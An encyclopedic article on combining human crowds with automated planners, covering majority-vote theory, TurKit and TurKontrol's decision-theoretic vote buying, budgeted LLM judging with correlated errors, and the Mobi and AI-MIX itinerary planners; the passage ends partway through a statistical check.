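# Combining human crowds with automated planners to supervise and improve AI systems

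## What crowds and planning software each contribute

Crowdsourcing splits work into small parts and offers them to a large, open group of people. Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops software to work out which actions will reach a goal, and in what order. Researchers began to combine the two around 2010, at first to get better results from online workers. The combination now helps supervise AI systems. People correct robots, advise driverless taxis and grade chatbots' answers, while software decides what to ask them and what to do with the replies.

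Combining crowds with planning software is attractive because their strengths hardly overlap. People can read a smudged receipt or recognize that a street market is not worth visiting in the rain. But they get tired, skim the instructions and rarely see more than their own part of a job. Software can keep track of a thousand half-finished jobs and check each one against a budget, though it can use only the facts and preferences people have given it.

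### Workers, requesters and planners

Amazon Mechanical Turk was a well-known place to hire a crowd for two decades. IEEE Spectrum traces it to a method Amazon had developed for its own operations, which spread low-skill but hard-to-automate work over many people. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, decided that other companies would pay for the same thing, and the marketplace opened in 2005. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that more than 500,000 workers eventually signed up. Kauffman, who relied on the site as a full-time job after an illness, writes that the work typically paid too little and that she had no meaningful choice about accepting it. Amazon closed the site on 30 September 2026, giving no reason beyond an assessment of its services. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes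 that AI systems were by then taking over some of the simple data tasks that the site had sent to people.

A *crowd* is a changing pool of people, paid or volunteer, any of whom may take the next task. The strangers who edit Wikipedia are a crowd, and so are the drivers waiting for a taxi firm's next call. *Planning to Control Crowd‐Sourced Workflows* (Weld, 2013) lists their motives as community, self-interest, fun and money. A *worker* is one member of the crowd, such as the driver who takes the call, and is usually called an *annotator* when the task is labelling data. The *requester* is the person or program that sets the task and pays for it, such as a shop owner who needs 1,000 product photographs sorted by colour.

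A *planner* is software that chooses actions, or sequences of actions, to reach a goal under stated constraints. For a car's route finder, the goal is an address, the actions are turns, and a constraint might be to avoid toll roads. A *workflow* is the order in which tasks pass between workers and software. At a newspaper, for example, a reporter writes, a spelling checker runs, an editor cuts and a proofreader signs off. Some workflows stay fixed, and others change as results come in. A *human-in-the-loop* system requests or accepts human input while it runs or learns. Examples include a self-checkout till that stops and calls an assistant when the weight in the bag looks wrong, and an image-recognition model that learns from boxes people have drawn around the objects in photographs.

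### Four ways to combine them

*Herding the Crowd* (Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to combine planning with crowdsourcing. The crowd can do the planning, it can supply knowledge that a planner then uses, or a planner can manage the crowd. People now also judge the text and plans that AI systems produce.

Software can manage a crowd in much the same way whatever the content of the task. The planner decides whether another answer is worth paying for and when to stop. TurKontrol, the subject of the first of the nine cases, does this for short pieces of writing.

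Software can also check plans that the crowd has made. For example, workers draft a day of sightseeing, and the planner adds up the hours and entrance fees and raises an alert when a total exceeds the requester's limit. AI-MIX, the second case, works along these lines. It needs a crowd because the planner's model is incomplete. The model may include opening hours and durations but almost nothing about what the requester would enjoy. Manikonda and colleagues accept that with a complete model of the domain and the requester's preferences, there would be little reason to pay anyone. Human-in-the-loop planning usually works the other way around, with the planner holding the full model and the person having to adapt to the planner. With a crowd, the software has to interpret suggestions written in ordinary prose.

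In other cases, people supply the knowledge or commands and an automated system acts on them. In Legion, the third case, several workers steer one robot at the same time. This group also includes the crowd-run assistant, which gradually takes over work from the people who run it, and the robots that learn from human interventions. Remote staff who advise driverless taxis explain scenes the car can't interpret.

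In the remaining arrangement, people judge what an AI system has produced. Annotators compare language-model answers, often alongside models doing the same work, and users supervise software agents that make their own plans. An agent may have only one user supervising it, which stretches the word "crowd". Automating parts of the engineering cycle involves several of these arrangements, because people label data, test models and approve changes, and software increasingly does part of each task.

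### Why asking several people helps

Individual workers are unreliable, and the simplest remedy is to ask several of them the same question and take the majority answer. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the theory in 1785, with juries in mind. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right, that each is more likely right than wrong, and that whether one is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

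Take three independent workers, each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, the factor of 3 being there because any one of them could be the one who slips. The majority is right in both situations, so the total is 0.784, or 78.4%. With five workers the same sum gives 83.7%. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label*, give the general formula for 2N + 1 workers of equal accuracy p:

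q = Σ C(2N+1, i) · p^(2N+1−i) · (1−p)^i, summed over i from 0 to N

Here q is the accuracy of the majority, i is the number of wrong answers, and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose which workers gave them. The gains shrink as the group grows. Going from one worker to three adds 8.4 percentage points, the next two workers add 5.3, and the two after that add 3.7. If workers are right less than half the time, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single worker.

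Assuming that all workers are equally accurate is convenient but often wrong. Sheng and colleagues also considered three workers whose accuracies are spread evenly around a middle value. If those are 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority vote is right about 78.5% of the time, which is better than the best worker alone. If they are 50%, 70% and 90%, the majority vote is right only 80% of the time, and the requester would do better to find the 90% worker and ignore the other two. So it can be better to learn which workers are accurate before buying more votes.

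Independence is the harder condition to meet. Workers who never talk to one another can still make the same errors because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who have never met can share misleading evidence, a misleading concept or a noisy room. Suppose that workers label each of 100 photographs as a wolf or a dog. Thirty show huskies in deep snow, which every worker takes for wolves, and every worker gets the other seventy right. Each worker is right 70% of the time, as before, but so is a majority of three or of five thousand, because every extra vote repeats the first.

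Real tasks usually fall in between. Suppose only twenty photographs fool everyone, and on the other eighty each worker is right 87.5% of the time, with independent errors. Individual accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of three now reaches 76.6% and a majority of five 78.7%. No crowd of any size can exceed 80%.

| Workers | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 90%, independent | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
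| Each right 70%, independent | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Each right 70%, one photograph in five fools everyone | 70% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Each right 70%, all making the same mistakes | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Each right 40%, independent | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

One response is to include the shared cause in the model. Weld, Mausam and Dai observe in *Human Intelligence Needs Artificial Intelligence* that workers' errors tend to rise together on hard questions, and they treat workers as independent only once the difficulty of the question is known. That helps, but the huskies mislead people, pushing their accuracy below 50%, where extra votes do harm. For this sort of reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the claim that larger groups tend to do better but rejects the claim that huge ones become infallible. Doubling the number of voters would not help a requester with the huskies,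 though a second photograph from another angle might help a good deal.

### Workflows designed by hand

Voting suits questions with a short list of possible answers. It works less well when the task is to write a paragraph, because no two workers will write the same one. Early designers dealt with this by alternating writing with voting. Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) built *TurKit*, a toolkit that let a program call on a Mechanical Turk worker much as it would call any other function, and used it to test *iterative improvement*. One worker writes a description, another tries to improve it, and a few more vote on whether the new version is better. The winning version goes into the next round.

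Their example of a lightning photograph shows how voting kept good changes to a description and rejected a bad one. The first worker wrote a single plain sentence. Two rounds of additions won four of five votes and then all five. The next worker replaced some of the detail with praise for the picture, and the program dropped that version because only one of five voters preferred it. By the sixth version, the text described the silhouetted trees and rooftops and the many arms of the bolt. Most of the successful changes in these experiments made the text longer, so it is somewhat unclear whether voters were rewarding quality or length.

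The method also worked on a passage that the researchers had blurred until it was nearly unreadable. The transcription was mostly gaps after four rounds, but only one word was wrong after twelve. The method's weakness is that workers lose the independence they would have if they worked separately. Each worker sees what the last one wrote, so a poor early guess can mislead later workers into sharing the same mistake.

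In *find-fix-verify*, a pattern that the Soylent word processor made popular, some workers mark the passages that need attention, others rewrite only those passages, and a third group votes on the rewrites. The first two steps are separate because a worker who did both could correct one obvious misspelling, collect the fee and leave the rest. The voters catch bad rewrites, including those that introduce new errors.

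A person has to design all this, and the number of choices grows quickly. In an example from Weld and colleagues, a requester who wants a sound recording transcribed could ask workers to type what they hear, or run speech recognition first and ask workers to correct its output. Which is better depends on the accuracy and price of each step. The requester also has to decide how long the clips should be. Long clips may slow the work down, since workers often prefer short jobs, but very short clips remove the context that helps workers make out a mumbled word.

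### Error rate, cost and delay

Such designs can be compared on three measures, whether they run a driverless taxi or caption a photo. The *error rate* is the share of final decisions that are wrong. *Human cost* is the time or money spent on people's work per decision. *Delay* is the time between needing a decision and getting it.

Little and colleagues recorded price and speed for a year of experiments. They paid $364.85 for 29,731 pieces of work, or about 1.2 cents each. For one-cent tasks, the first answer arrived after four minutes on average, and the fastest took seven seconds. A four-minute wait is fine for somebody who wants a photograph described, but far too long for a robot about to hit a table leg. A low price can also mean that the workers earned very little, which was Kauffman's complaint.

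Improving accuracy, price or speed usually worsens one of the others. Suppose again that workers are independent and right 70% of the time. Buying five answers at once lowers the error rate from 30% to 16.3%, at five times the price of a single answer. With TurKit's cheaper voting rule, a program asks three workers, then buys further answers one at a time until some option has three votes. The outcome is the same as a majority of five, so the error rate is still 16.3%, but the program needs only about 3.9 answers on average. This rule can take longer, because in roughly a quarter of cases the program has to wait for a fourth answer and then a fifth instead of requesting all five at the start.

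Even the cheaper rule treats every worker as equally reliable and doesn't balance the price of another answer against the harm of a wrong one. Weld and colleagues argue that nobody can choose the best number of voters or improvement rounds in advance. Their earlier system, TurKontrol, sets both numbers during the work.

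## Software that decides which human judgements to buy

TurKontrol runs TurKit's loop of rewriting a picture's description and voting on the result, but after each answer the software decides whether to buy another vote, pay for another improvement, or submit the better version and stop. Dai, Mausam and Weld developed the theory and tried it in simulation in *Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (2010), then tested it on Mechanical Turk a year later. They wanted to buy votes where the votes could change the outcome, whereas TurKit's standard rule buys about the same number in every round.

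### Quality that nobody can see

The software needs a measure of how good a description is. Dai and colleagues define the quality of a text, q, as the probability that an average, diligent worker who tries to improve it will fail. "A man in a room" has a quality near 0, because almost anyone who can see the picture could add something. At 0.5, an attempt to improve the text is as likely to make it worse as better. The version the worker produces has its own quality, q′.

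Nobody can measure these numbers directly from a text, and votes are only rough evidence of them. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the job as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden and the software has only a probability for each possible state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action.

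| Part of a POMDP | In TurKontrol |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The true qualities of the old and new versions, q and q′ |
| Belief | A probability distribution over the values that q and q′ might have |
| Actions | Buy a vote, buy an improvement, or submit the better version |
| Observation | A worker's vote for one version or the other |
| Reward | The submitted text's value to the requester, minus all payments to workers |

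To calculate the reward, the software needs a *utility function*, U(q), which puts a dollar value on each level of quality. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for every possible belief.

Buying a vote changes only the software's belief about the two texts, while buying an improvement also changes the state by adding a new text of unknown quality. Votes on the new text also provide evidence about the old one. If a skilled worker has tried to improve a description and voters can hardly tell the difference, the original was probably already good, so the software raises its estimate of q.

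### How much one vote tells

Because workers' errors rise together on hard questions, TurKontrol's model includes a difficulty d, between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two texts are in quality:

d = 1 − |q − q′|^M

M is a constant that sets how quickly the comparison gets easier as the gap widens. The model assumes that, for a given d, workers' errors are independent. A worker's accuracy a depends on d and on that worker's own error parameter, γ:

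a = ½[1 + (1 − d)^γ]

A worker with γ = 0 makes no mistakes. As γ or d rises, accuracy falls towards 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

Suppose, with invented values, that M is 0.5, the two versions differ in quality by 0.2, and the software starts with no information about which is better. The square root of 0.2 is 0.447, so d is 1 − 0.447 = 0.553. The probability that a worker is right is then ½(1 + 0.447), or about 72%, if γ = 1, and ½(1 + 0.2), or 60%, if γ = 2.

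Now two γ = 1 workers vote for the new version. Each vote multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.724/0.276, or 2.62, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to about 6.9:1, and the belief that the new version is better reaches 87%. Then a γ = 2 worker votes against it, which multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6 and lowers the belief to 82%. A majority count would show only two votes to one, a result that would leave the belief at 72% if all three workers had γ = 1.

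TurKontrol keeps revising its estimate of each worker. After a correct vote it lowers γ in proportion to d, and after a wrong one it raises γ in proportion to 1 − d. Workers therefore gain most from getting a hard question right and lose most from getting an easy one wrong. A vote counts as correct if it matches the software's final estimate of the answer, so someone who was right when everybody else was wrong loses credit.

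### When another vote is worth its price

A vote has value only if it might change what the software does. For each way the vote could go, TurKontrol finds which version would then have the highest expected utility. It averages these utilities and compares the result with the expected utility of submitting now. The vote is worth buying if the gain is larger than its price.

Suppose each unit of quality in the example is worth $25 to the requester, so picking the worse version loses 0.2 × $25, or $5. Before any votes, the software can only guess. One vote from a γ = 1 worker raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 72.4%, a gain worth about $1.12, which is far more than the one cent the vote costs.

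After the three votes, the belief is at 82%, and one more γ = 1 vote would move it to 92% or 64%. The software would submit the new version in both cases, so that vote is worth nothing on its own. Two more votes could change the decision, because there is a 16% chance that both go against the new version, which would push the belief down to 40% and make the software keep the old text. In those cases, keeping the old text is worth $1 more on average than submitting the new version, so the plan is worth about 16 cents. It costs about 1.4 cents, because the software needs the second vote only if the first goes against the new version. If picking the worse version lost only 5 cents, the same plan would be worth less than a fifth of a cent, and the software should stop buying votes.

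A planner that looked only one step ahead would miss this and stop too early. TurKontrol therefore evaluates every sequence of actions up to a set length, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again when the result comes in. It includes rewrites in the same comparison, weighing the expected quality of another rewrite against its higher price. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, looking two steps ahead beat looking one, and four steps were hardly better than three. Each extra step multiplied the computing time by about ten. The lookahead also beat a more elaborate solver that divided the range of possible beliefs into a grid. *TurKPF* (2014) later recast the system as a particle filter, a method that approximates a belief with a large set of sample values.

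As a control in the simulations, Dai and colleagues built a fixed workflow that used TurKontrol's average numbers of rounds and votes, rounded to whole numbers. TurKontrol still got up to 19.7% more utility from workers of middling accuracy, which the researchers attributed to better use of votes, such as buying more of them in late rounds. The advantage vanished with very inaccurate workers. Their later simulations of yes-or-no questions showed a similar pattern, with the largest gains on questions of medium difficulty, because easy questions don't require careful choices about buying votes and extra votes hardly help on very hard ones.

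### What the model cost to learn

The formulas need numerical values before they can be used. Dai, Mausam and Weld (2011), in *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated these values from real workers' answers. They spent $4.50 to have 50 people compare 20 pairs of descriptions, and dropped five people as spammers. Three computer scientists agreed on the right answer and the difficulty for each pair. The researchers then looked for the γ values that made the remaining 45 workers' votes most probable.

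With all 45 votes on each question, the model was right 80.01% of the time and a simple majority vote 80%, so the model added almost nothing. It helped more when there were fewer votes. With five votes, the model was about as accurate as a majority vote with 11, and with 11 votes it was right 79.3% of the time.

Measuring how rewriting changes a description's quality cost another $16.50, with ten workers each rewriting ten descriptions. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*, report that the average quality after a rewrite, q′, was close to a linear function of the quality before it, q′ = 0.35 + 0.34q. A description of quality 0.1 rises to about 0.38 on average, while one of 0.8 falls to about 0.62. The break-even point is near 0.53. Early rewrites can therefore go through almost unchecked, but later ones mostly make the text worse, so voters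 have to pick out the few that help.

The researchers also needed a cheap way to measure quality. Following the definition literally meant asking 22 workers to improve each text and then holding votes on every attempt. Averaging ten workers' scores, at one cent a score, typically gave a result within about 0.1 of the one from that method. The researchers used this average to measure quality in the live test.

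### The test with real workers

For the live test, Dai and colleagues ran both workflows, TurKontrol and TurKit, on 40 new pictures. 655 workers took part, 57 of them in both workflows. Each improvement cost 5 cents and each vote 1 cent, and the utility function was $25 × q. TurKontrol averaged 6.25 rounds and cost about 46 cents per picture. They set the number of TurKit rounds so that both workflows cost the same.

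TurKontrol's descriptions averaged 0.67 in quality against 0.60 for TurKit's, a statistically significant improvement of about 11%. They were also more consistent, and TurKit produced the two worst descriptions in the experiment, both below 0.3. Workers scored the descriptions, so any preference for long ones would have affected both systems' results, though perhaps not equally.

To match TurKontrol's quality, the fixed workflow had to run 8.76 rounds per picture, compared with TurKontrol's 6.25. Dai and colleagues report that the fixed workflow spent 28.7% more money, but their figures suggest a larger increase, because 8.76 is 40% above 6.25. Dividing the difference by 8.76 gives 28.7%, which would make that figure TurKontrol's saving.

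TurKit used about 2.45 votes in every round. TurKontrol usually bought none in the first two rounds, when nearly any rewrite would help, and bought more and more as the descriptions got harder to improve. It bought fewer in the eighth round because improvements were so rare by then that one vote against a new version was often enough to reject it. Dai and colleagues write that no human expert had predicted this pattern.

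One of the pictures was a film still of Gene Hackman crouching beside a hotel toilet with a toolbox. Both workflows paid for six improvements, and TurKontrol bought 14 votes while TurKit bought 13. TurKontrol's final text correctly placed the scene in *The Conversation* and explained that the toolbox hid a tape recorder. TurKit's final text said the actor was wondering how to repair the toilet. The researchers think TurKit went wrong in the sixth round, where it used only three votes. TurKontrol had bought six votes at the same stage, and all six agreed.

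Learning the model cost $21, more than TurKontrol spent on the 40 pictures. The two readings of the cost figure imply a saving of 13 to 18 cents a picture, so the learning would pay for itself after roughly 115 to 160 pictures. A requester with thousands of pictures would recover the cost, but one with fifty would not.

### Asking the question another way

Rewording a question sometimes helps more than collecting another vote. *AgentHunt*, which Dai and colleagues built on the same model, chooses between two workflows for one task and gives each worker a separate error parameter for each workflow. The task was to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. In TagFlow, workers picked a set of category tags directly. In WikiFlow, they picked the Wikipedia article that matched the name, and the software looked up the tags.

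Training data for the two workflows cost $60. Workers found TagFlow very slightly easier on average, so AgentHunt always started with it. It switched to WikiFlow when the answers so far suggested that the tags were confusing for that name. With "Washington", for example, a worker might struggle to choose between several nearly identical sets of location tags but easily recognize the right article.

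| Live test on 106 names | Correct | Answers bought per name |
|---|---|---|
| TurKontrol, TagFlow only | 85.85% | 4.21 |
| TurKontrol with a higher penalty for errors | 84.91% | 6.26 |
| AgentHunt | 92.45% | 5.81 |
| AgentHunt, learning as it works | 93.40% | 7.25 |

AgentHunt had half the error rate of the version of TurKontrol that spent a similar amount, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison rests on eight wrong answers against 16. Raising TurKontrol's penalty for errors made it buy about two more answers per name without improving its accuracy. As with the husky photographs, asking the question differently would have helped more than collecting another vote.

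The version that learns as it works began without training data. It bought more answers, but its overall utility was not significantly different from AgentHunt's, so a requester may be able to skip the training phase.

### Where the model breaks

TurKontrol represents quality as a single number, but workers who care about different things will disagree about whether an accurate but clumsy description is better than a fluent one that gets the toolbox wrong. The requester also has to give the number a dollar value, and Dai and colleagues concede that few people could write down their own utility function. They suggest working backwards from a budget or a target accuracy, which people find easier to state. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a single true label doesn't suit subjective tasks where the spread of opinion is what matters. Software for those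 tasks has to choose which people or models to ask, as well as how many.

The assumption that votes are independent once the difficulty is known also has a gap in it. Under the accuracy formula, nobody can do worse than a coin toss. But on four of the 20 training pairs, most of the crowd disagreed with the experts, and this is why no method got past 80%. TurKontrol can't represent a question that misleads most people. It reads a lopsided vote for the wrong answer as strong evidence and stops early. (The experts were three computer scientists judging prose, so the crowd may have had a point on some of the four.)

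The numbers also apply to only one kind of task. Workers' skill at comparing picture descriptions is a poor guide to how well they transcribe speech, and accuracy can drift as people tire or gain practice. Dai and colleagues proposed a library of task types, so that a new workflow could reuse parameters from similar ones, but someone would still have to check that those parameters fit.

### When the voters are language models

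Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on this budget problem replaces some or all of the workers with language models. The models' answers are cheap, but a requester who needs millions of them still has to decide when to stop. In the simplest case, the requester asks one model the same question repeatedly and takes its most common answer. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses a stopping rule that Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the rule treats the leader's true share of the votes between the two as a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half passes a threshold.

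With a 95% threshold, four identical answers are enough, because they give a probability of 96.9%. If one answer disagrees, six must agree. *BARS* (2026) compares several such rules, including one that stops once a set number of answers in a row agree. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) starts from the pattern of answers to related questions, much as TurKontrol assumes that a new worker is average until it has evidence. All these rules estimate which answer the model would give most often if it were asked indefinitely. That answer may still be wrong, and more samples from the same model may not help.

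Other researchers fix the budget and study how to divide it. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) divides a set number of calls among the items a model is scoring, to keep the worst error small. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) adds AgentHunt's problem of choosing between sources. Each judge has a known price but an unknown reliability that varies by item.

Buying judgements adaptively can save much of the budget, but it can also produce precise estimates that are wrong. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in estimating how many of 100 answers a judge model would reliably give top marks. Choosing each call adaptively matched the accuracy of an equal split with 81–88% less budget. But when the software used a statistical model that fitted one judge's scores poorly, its 90% intervals contained the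 true number in only 13–23% of runs. It had concentrated its calls on the items that the statistical model described worst, so its intervals narrowed around the wrong figure sooner. The calls were simulated, but TurKontrol is open to the same failure if its accuracy formula doesn't fit the workers.

Language models also break the independence assumption much more severely than one might expect of systems from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

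n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄]

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges at that level of correlation could never raise this figure above about 2.6.

Kohli's test bears on TurKontrol's assumption. If the nine models serving as judges had kept their individual error rates at each level of difficulty but made their mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when difficulty was divided into ten levels instead of three. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the questions. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges, which is close to what let TurKontrol manage with half the votes,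 raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and people disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so the figures may not carry over to newer models or clearer tasks.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for labelling shop products, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were much more closely correlated within a model family than between families, so a new prompt added less than a new family did. Kohli found only a small difference between the two, and in each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the judges came from different companies. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members, while Kohli's best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. A requester would have to measure the correlation between judges' errors on their own task before paying for a large panel.

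People can supply some of the missing independence. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent votes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarizes a study by Abels and Lenaerts (2025), which found that mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than groups of either alone.

The planner must then decide which items to send to a person. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses expert labels where a model is least certain and guarantees, with high probability, that the overall error rate stays under a chosen cap. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use two uncertainty thresholds to divide items among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person. Using a sample of items with human labels, they choose the cheapest pair of thresholds whose error rate, with a safety margin,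 stays under the cap. This is close to what Dai and colleagues had hoped for, because the requester only names an acceptable error rate and never has to write a utility function.

With a 5% cap, HyPAC cut costs by 46% to 86% on five benchmarks compared with using human labels for every item. Those savings depend on generous assumptions. Zeng and colleagues treated human labels as always correct and priced each one as if it were a model's answer of 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models produce). They also didn't count the cost of the sample used to set the thresholds. Real annotators make mistakes, and they will make more than average when a system sends them the hardest items.

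As a rough guide, *ACT as Human* (2025) suggests that requesters measure the model's error rate and pay people to check that share of the items, plus a buffer. The buffer is needed because the software that picks out suspect labels misses some of them. A buffer of 10% nearly closed the gap in the final system's performance on four of six datasets.

Careful selection matters less as judgements get cheaper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for training hate-speech detectors on TikTok data. The 25,000 model labels cost $29, about a tenth of the price of the human labels, and gave better results for three of the four detectors. The study also tried four methods of choosing which items to label, and none was consistently better than picking at random.

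## A planner that criticises the crowd's plans

TurKontrol decides how many votes to buy without analysing the text that people are voting on. That is enough for picture descriptions, but the parts of a sightseeing plan depend on one another. An extra hour in a museum makes lunch late and may put the last stop past closing time, and the worker who added the hour may not notice. Software that checks the plan can flag such problems for the crowd to fix.

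### Mobi's automatic alerts

*Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints* (Zhang, Law and colleagues, 2012) presents Mobi, an early system of this kind. The requester describes a trip in ordinary prose and adds numerical limits, such as at least two hours on "cool artsy things". Workers see the whole itinerary on one page, beside a map and a list of everyone's ideas, and can change any part of it. Workers who suggest an activity also say which category it belongs to, so Mobi can add up the hours without a definition of "cool artsy things". After every edit, it recalculates the totals and travel times and lists each broken limit at the top of the page as a to-do item with a suggested fix.

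To test the to-do alerts, Zhang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers plan a day in each of eight American cities, once with the alerts and once without, at 15 cents a task. With alerts, the crowd needed 16.5 tasks on average to meet all the requester's numerical limits for the first time. Without them, it needed at least 39.5 on average, a lower bound because in some cities the crowd never met all the limits. A plan therefore cost about $2.50 with alerts and $6 without, and the difference was statistically significant even with only eight cities. In the Chicago plan without alerts, the crowd broke a limit it had already met and left it broken for a long time. When a worker broke a limit in this way with alerts on, that worker kept editing until the plan met every limit again.

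Zhang and colleagues then let ten people use Mobi to plan real trips. These users gave the suggested activities an average of 4.03 out of 5, and all of them said the plan met most or all of their requirements. But one complained that there was "far far far too much packed into a single day". Nobody had set a limit on how full the day could be, and Mobi raised an alert whenever the activities fell well short of the hours available, which encouraged fuller plans.

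### Interpretation and steering

Mobi's software can count hours and activities, but it contains no knowledge of what a museum visit involves. *AI-MIX* (Manikonda, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2014) adds a planner with a small model of sightseeing. The paper describes two problems such a planner has to solve. *Interpretation* means working out from people's text what the requester wants and what the workers are proposing. *Steering* means guiding the workers towards a better plan when the planner's model covers only part of the problem.

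Having workers fill in a form makes their input easier to interpret, but they may leave out useful details that have no box. The alternative is to extract the structure from free text. Talamadupula and Kambhampati (2013), in an earlier paper also titled *Herding the Crowd*, imagine a worker on a campus-tour task who suggests going to the student union at lunchtime because of the shows there. The software has to extract an action (going to the union), a time (lunch) and a goal (entertainment) from that sentence. AI-MIX combines the two methods, with boxes for cost and duration and free text for the rest.

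Steering is difficult because the planner's objections can be wrong. On the campus tour, a planner might reject a route that wanders across campus because a shorter one exists, even though the visitor had asked to see the campus. *Real-Time Collaborative Planning with the Crowd* (Lasecki, Bigham and colleagues, 2012) proposed that the software learn the knowledge it lacks from the crowd while the crowd plans. AI-MIX starts with a small model, which includes synonym lists the researchers wrote by hand, and workers can add new kinds of activity to it.

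### One suggestion, step by step

Suppose a requester wants a day in New York with a museum, a Broadway show and an Italian dinner. A worker types "Explore the Museum of Modern Art" under the museum tag and enters a duration of two hours and a cost of $30.

AI-MIX first labels each word's part of speech, then takes the verb as the activity and the noun as the place. "Explore" is on its list of synonyms for *visit*, one of the general actions in the planner's model. The model uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format that describes each action by its effects and its *preconditions*, which must hold before the action can happen. For *visit*, AI-MIX brings up three preconditions: getting to the place, the entrance fee and the visiting hours. Each becomes a to-do item, so one worker might reply with a subway line and another with the opening times.

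The software also compares the two hours and the $30 with the requester's limits. If the requester had allowed only one hour for museums, the software would add the excess to the to-do list. Workers can add their own criticisms, which look the same on the page as the planner's. An item disappears once somebody submits an activity that answers it, and Manikonda and colleagues describe no check on whether the answer is correct.

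In the full system they described in 2017, a logic program then builds the timetable. The program is a set of rules for a valid day, and a solver searches for a schedule that breaks none of them. Some rules are general: no two activities may overlap, each requested activity must appear at least once, and an activity must stay in one place and run without a gap. Others apply to particular activities, such as dinner, which must fall between 6 and 10 p.m. The worker's entry adds a rule that the museum takes two hours. If another worker says coffee should be at ten, that becomes a rule too.

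Several schedules usually satisfy all the rules, and AI-MIX accepts any of them. If coffee is at ten, the museum visit could start at eleven or three. The solver ignores cost, and the rules that Manikonda and colleagues list don't cover travel time. A schedule could therefore satisfy them all and still send the visitor back and forth across Manhattan.

### The test on Mechanical Turk

Manikonda and colleagues compared three versions of AI-MIX on Mechanical Turk, paying 20 cents a task. The first took suggestions in free text and gave no feedback. The second checked cost and duration, roughly as Mobi did, and the third added the planner's to-do items. None of them built a timetable, because the solver couldn't run on the site. More than 150 workers responded, and the analysis covers 35 of them.

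In a one-day comparison, the version without feedback got no responses and the full version got four. The researchers acknowledge that workers may have been tired by then, or already used to the other interface. The main comparison, between the second and third versions, ran for two days on six cities.

| | Cost and duration checks | Checks plus planner's to-do items |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 28 | 39 |
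| Average time per task | 3 min 9 s | 1 min 26 s |
| Average number of items still open at the end | 3.83 | 10.5 |

The researchers suggest that the planner's items encouraged people to take part. If each of the 67 responses had been equally likely to go to either version, a split at least this favourable to the planner would occur about 11% of the time. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because one worker could submit up to ten tasks, so the responses weren't independent.

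They also took the shorter task times as a sign that workers were less likely to tire. A simpler explanation is that looking up a museum's opening hours is less work than thinking of something to do in New York. Because the fee was a flat 20 cents, the shorter times meant the requester paid about 14 cents per minute of work instead of 6.

The planner also created items faster than workers cleared them, and neither version finished any city. This is a problem for the full system because it builds its timetable only after the crowd has dealt with the whole list. The planner might have created fewer questions if it had been able to identify which ones were worth 20 cents.

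Manikonda and colleagues judged the quality of the plans using two sample lists for New York. They criticized the list made without the planner as repetitive because it had three entries for a show, one of which was only "Go to show". The list made with the planner was more detailed and covered more of what the requester had asked for. But it also contained two musicals, two Italian dinners and three suggestions for lunch, so somebody still had to choose between them.

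### Did workers prefer the planner's criticisms?

Workers acted on 7 of the planner's 45 criticisms and on none of the 8 from other workers. Manikonda and colleagues took this as a sign that workers found the planner's criticisms more relevant.

The numbers are too small to support much. Workers acted on 7 of 53 criticisms in all. If the source made no difference, the probability that all seven would come from the planner's 45 is

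C(45, 7) / C(53, 7) ≈ 0.29

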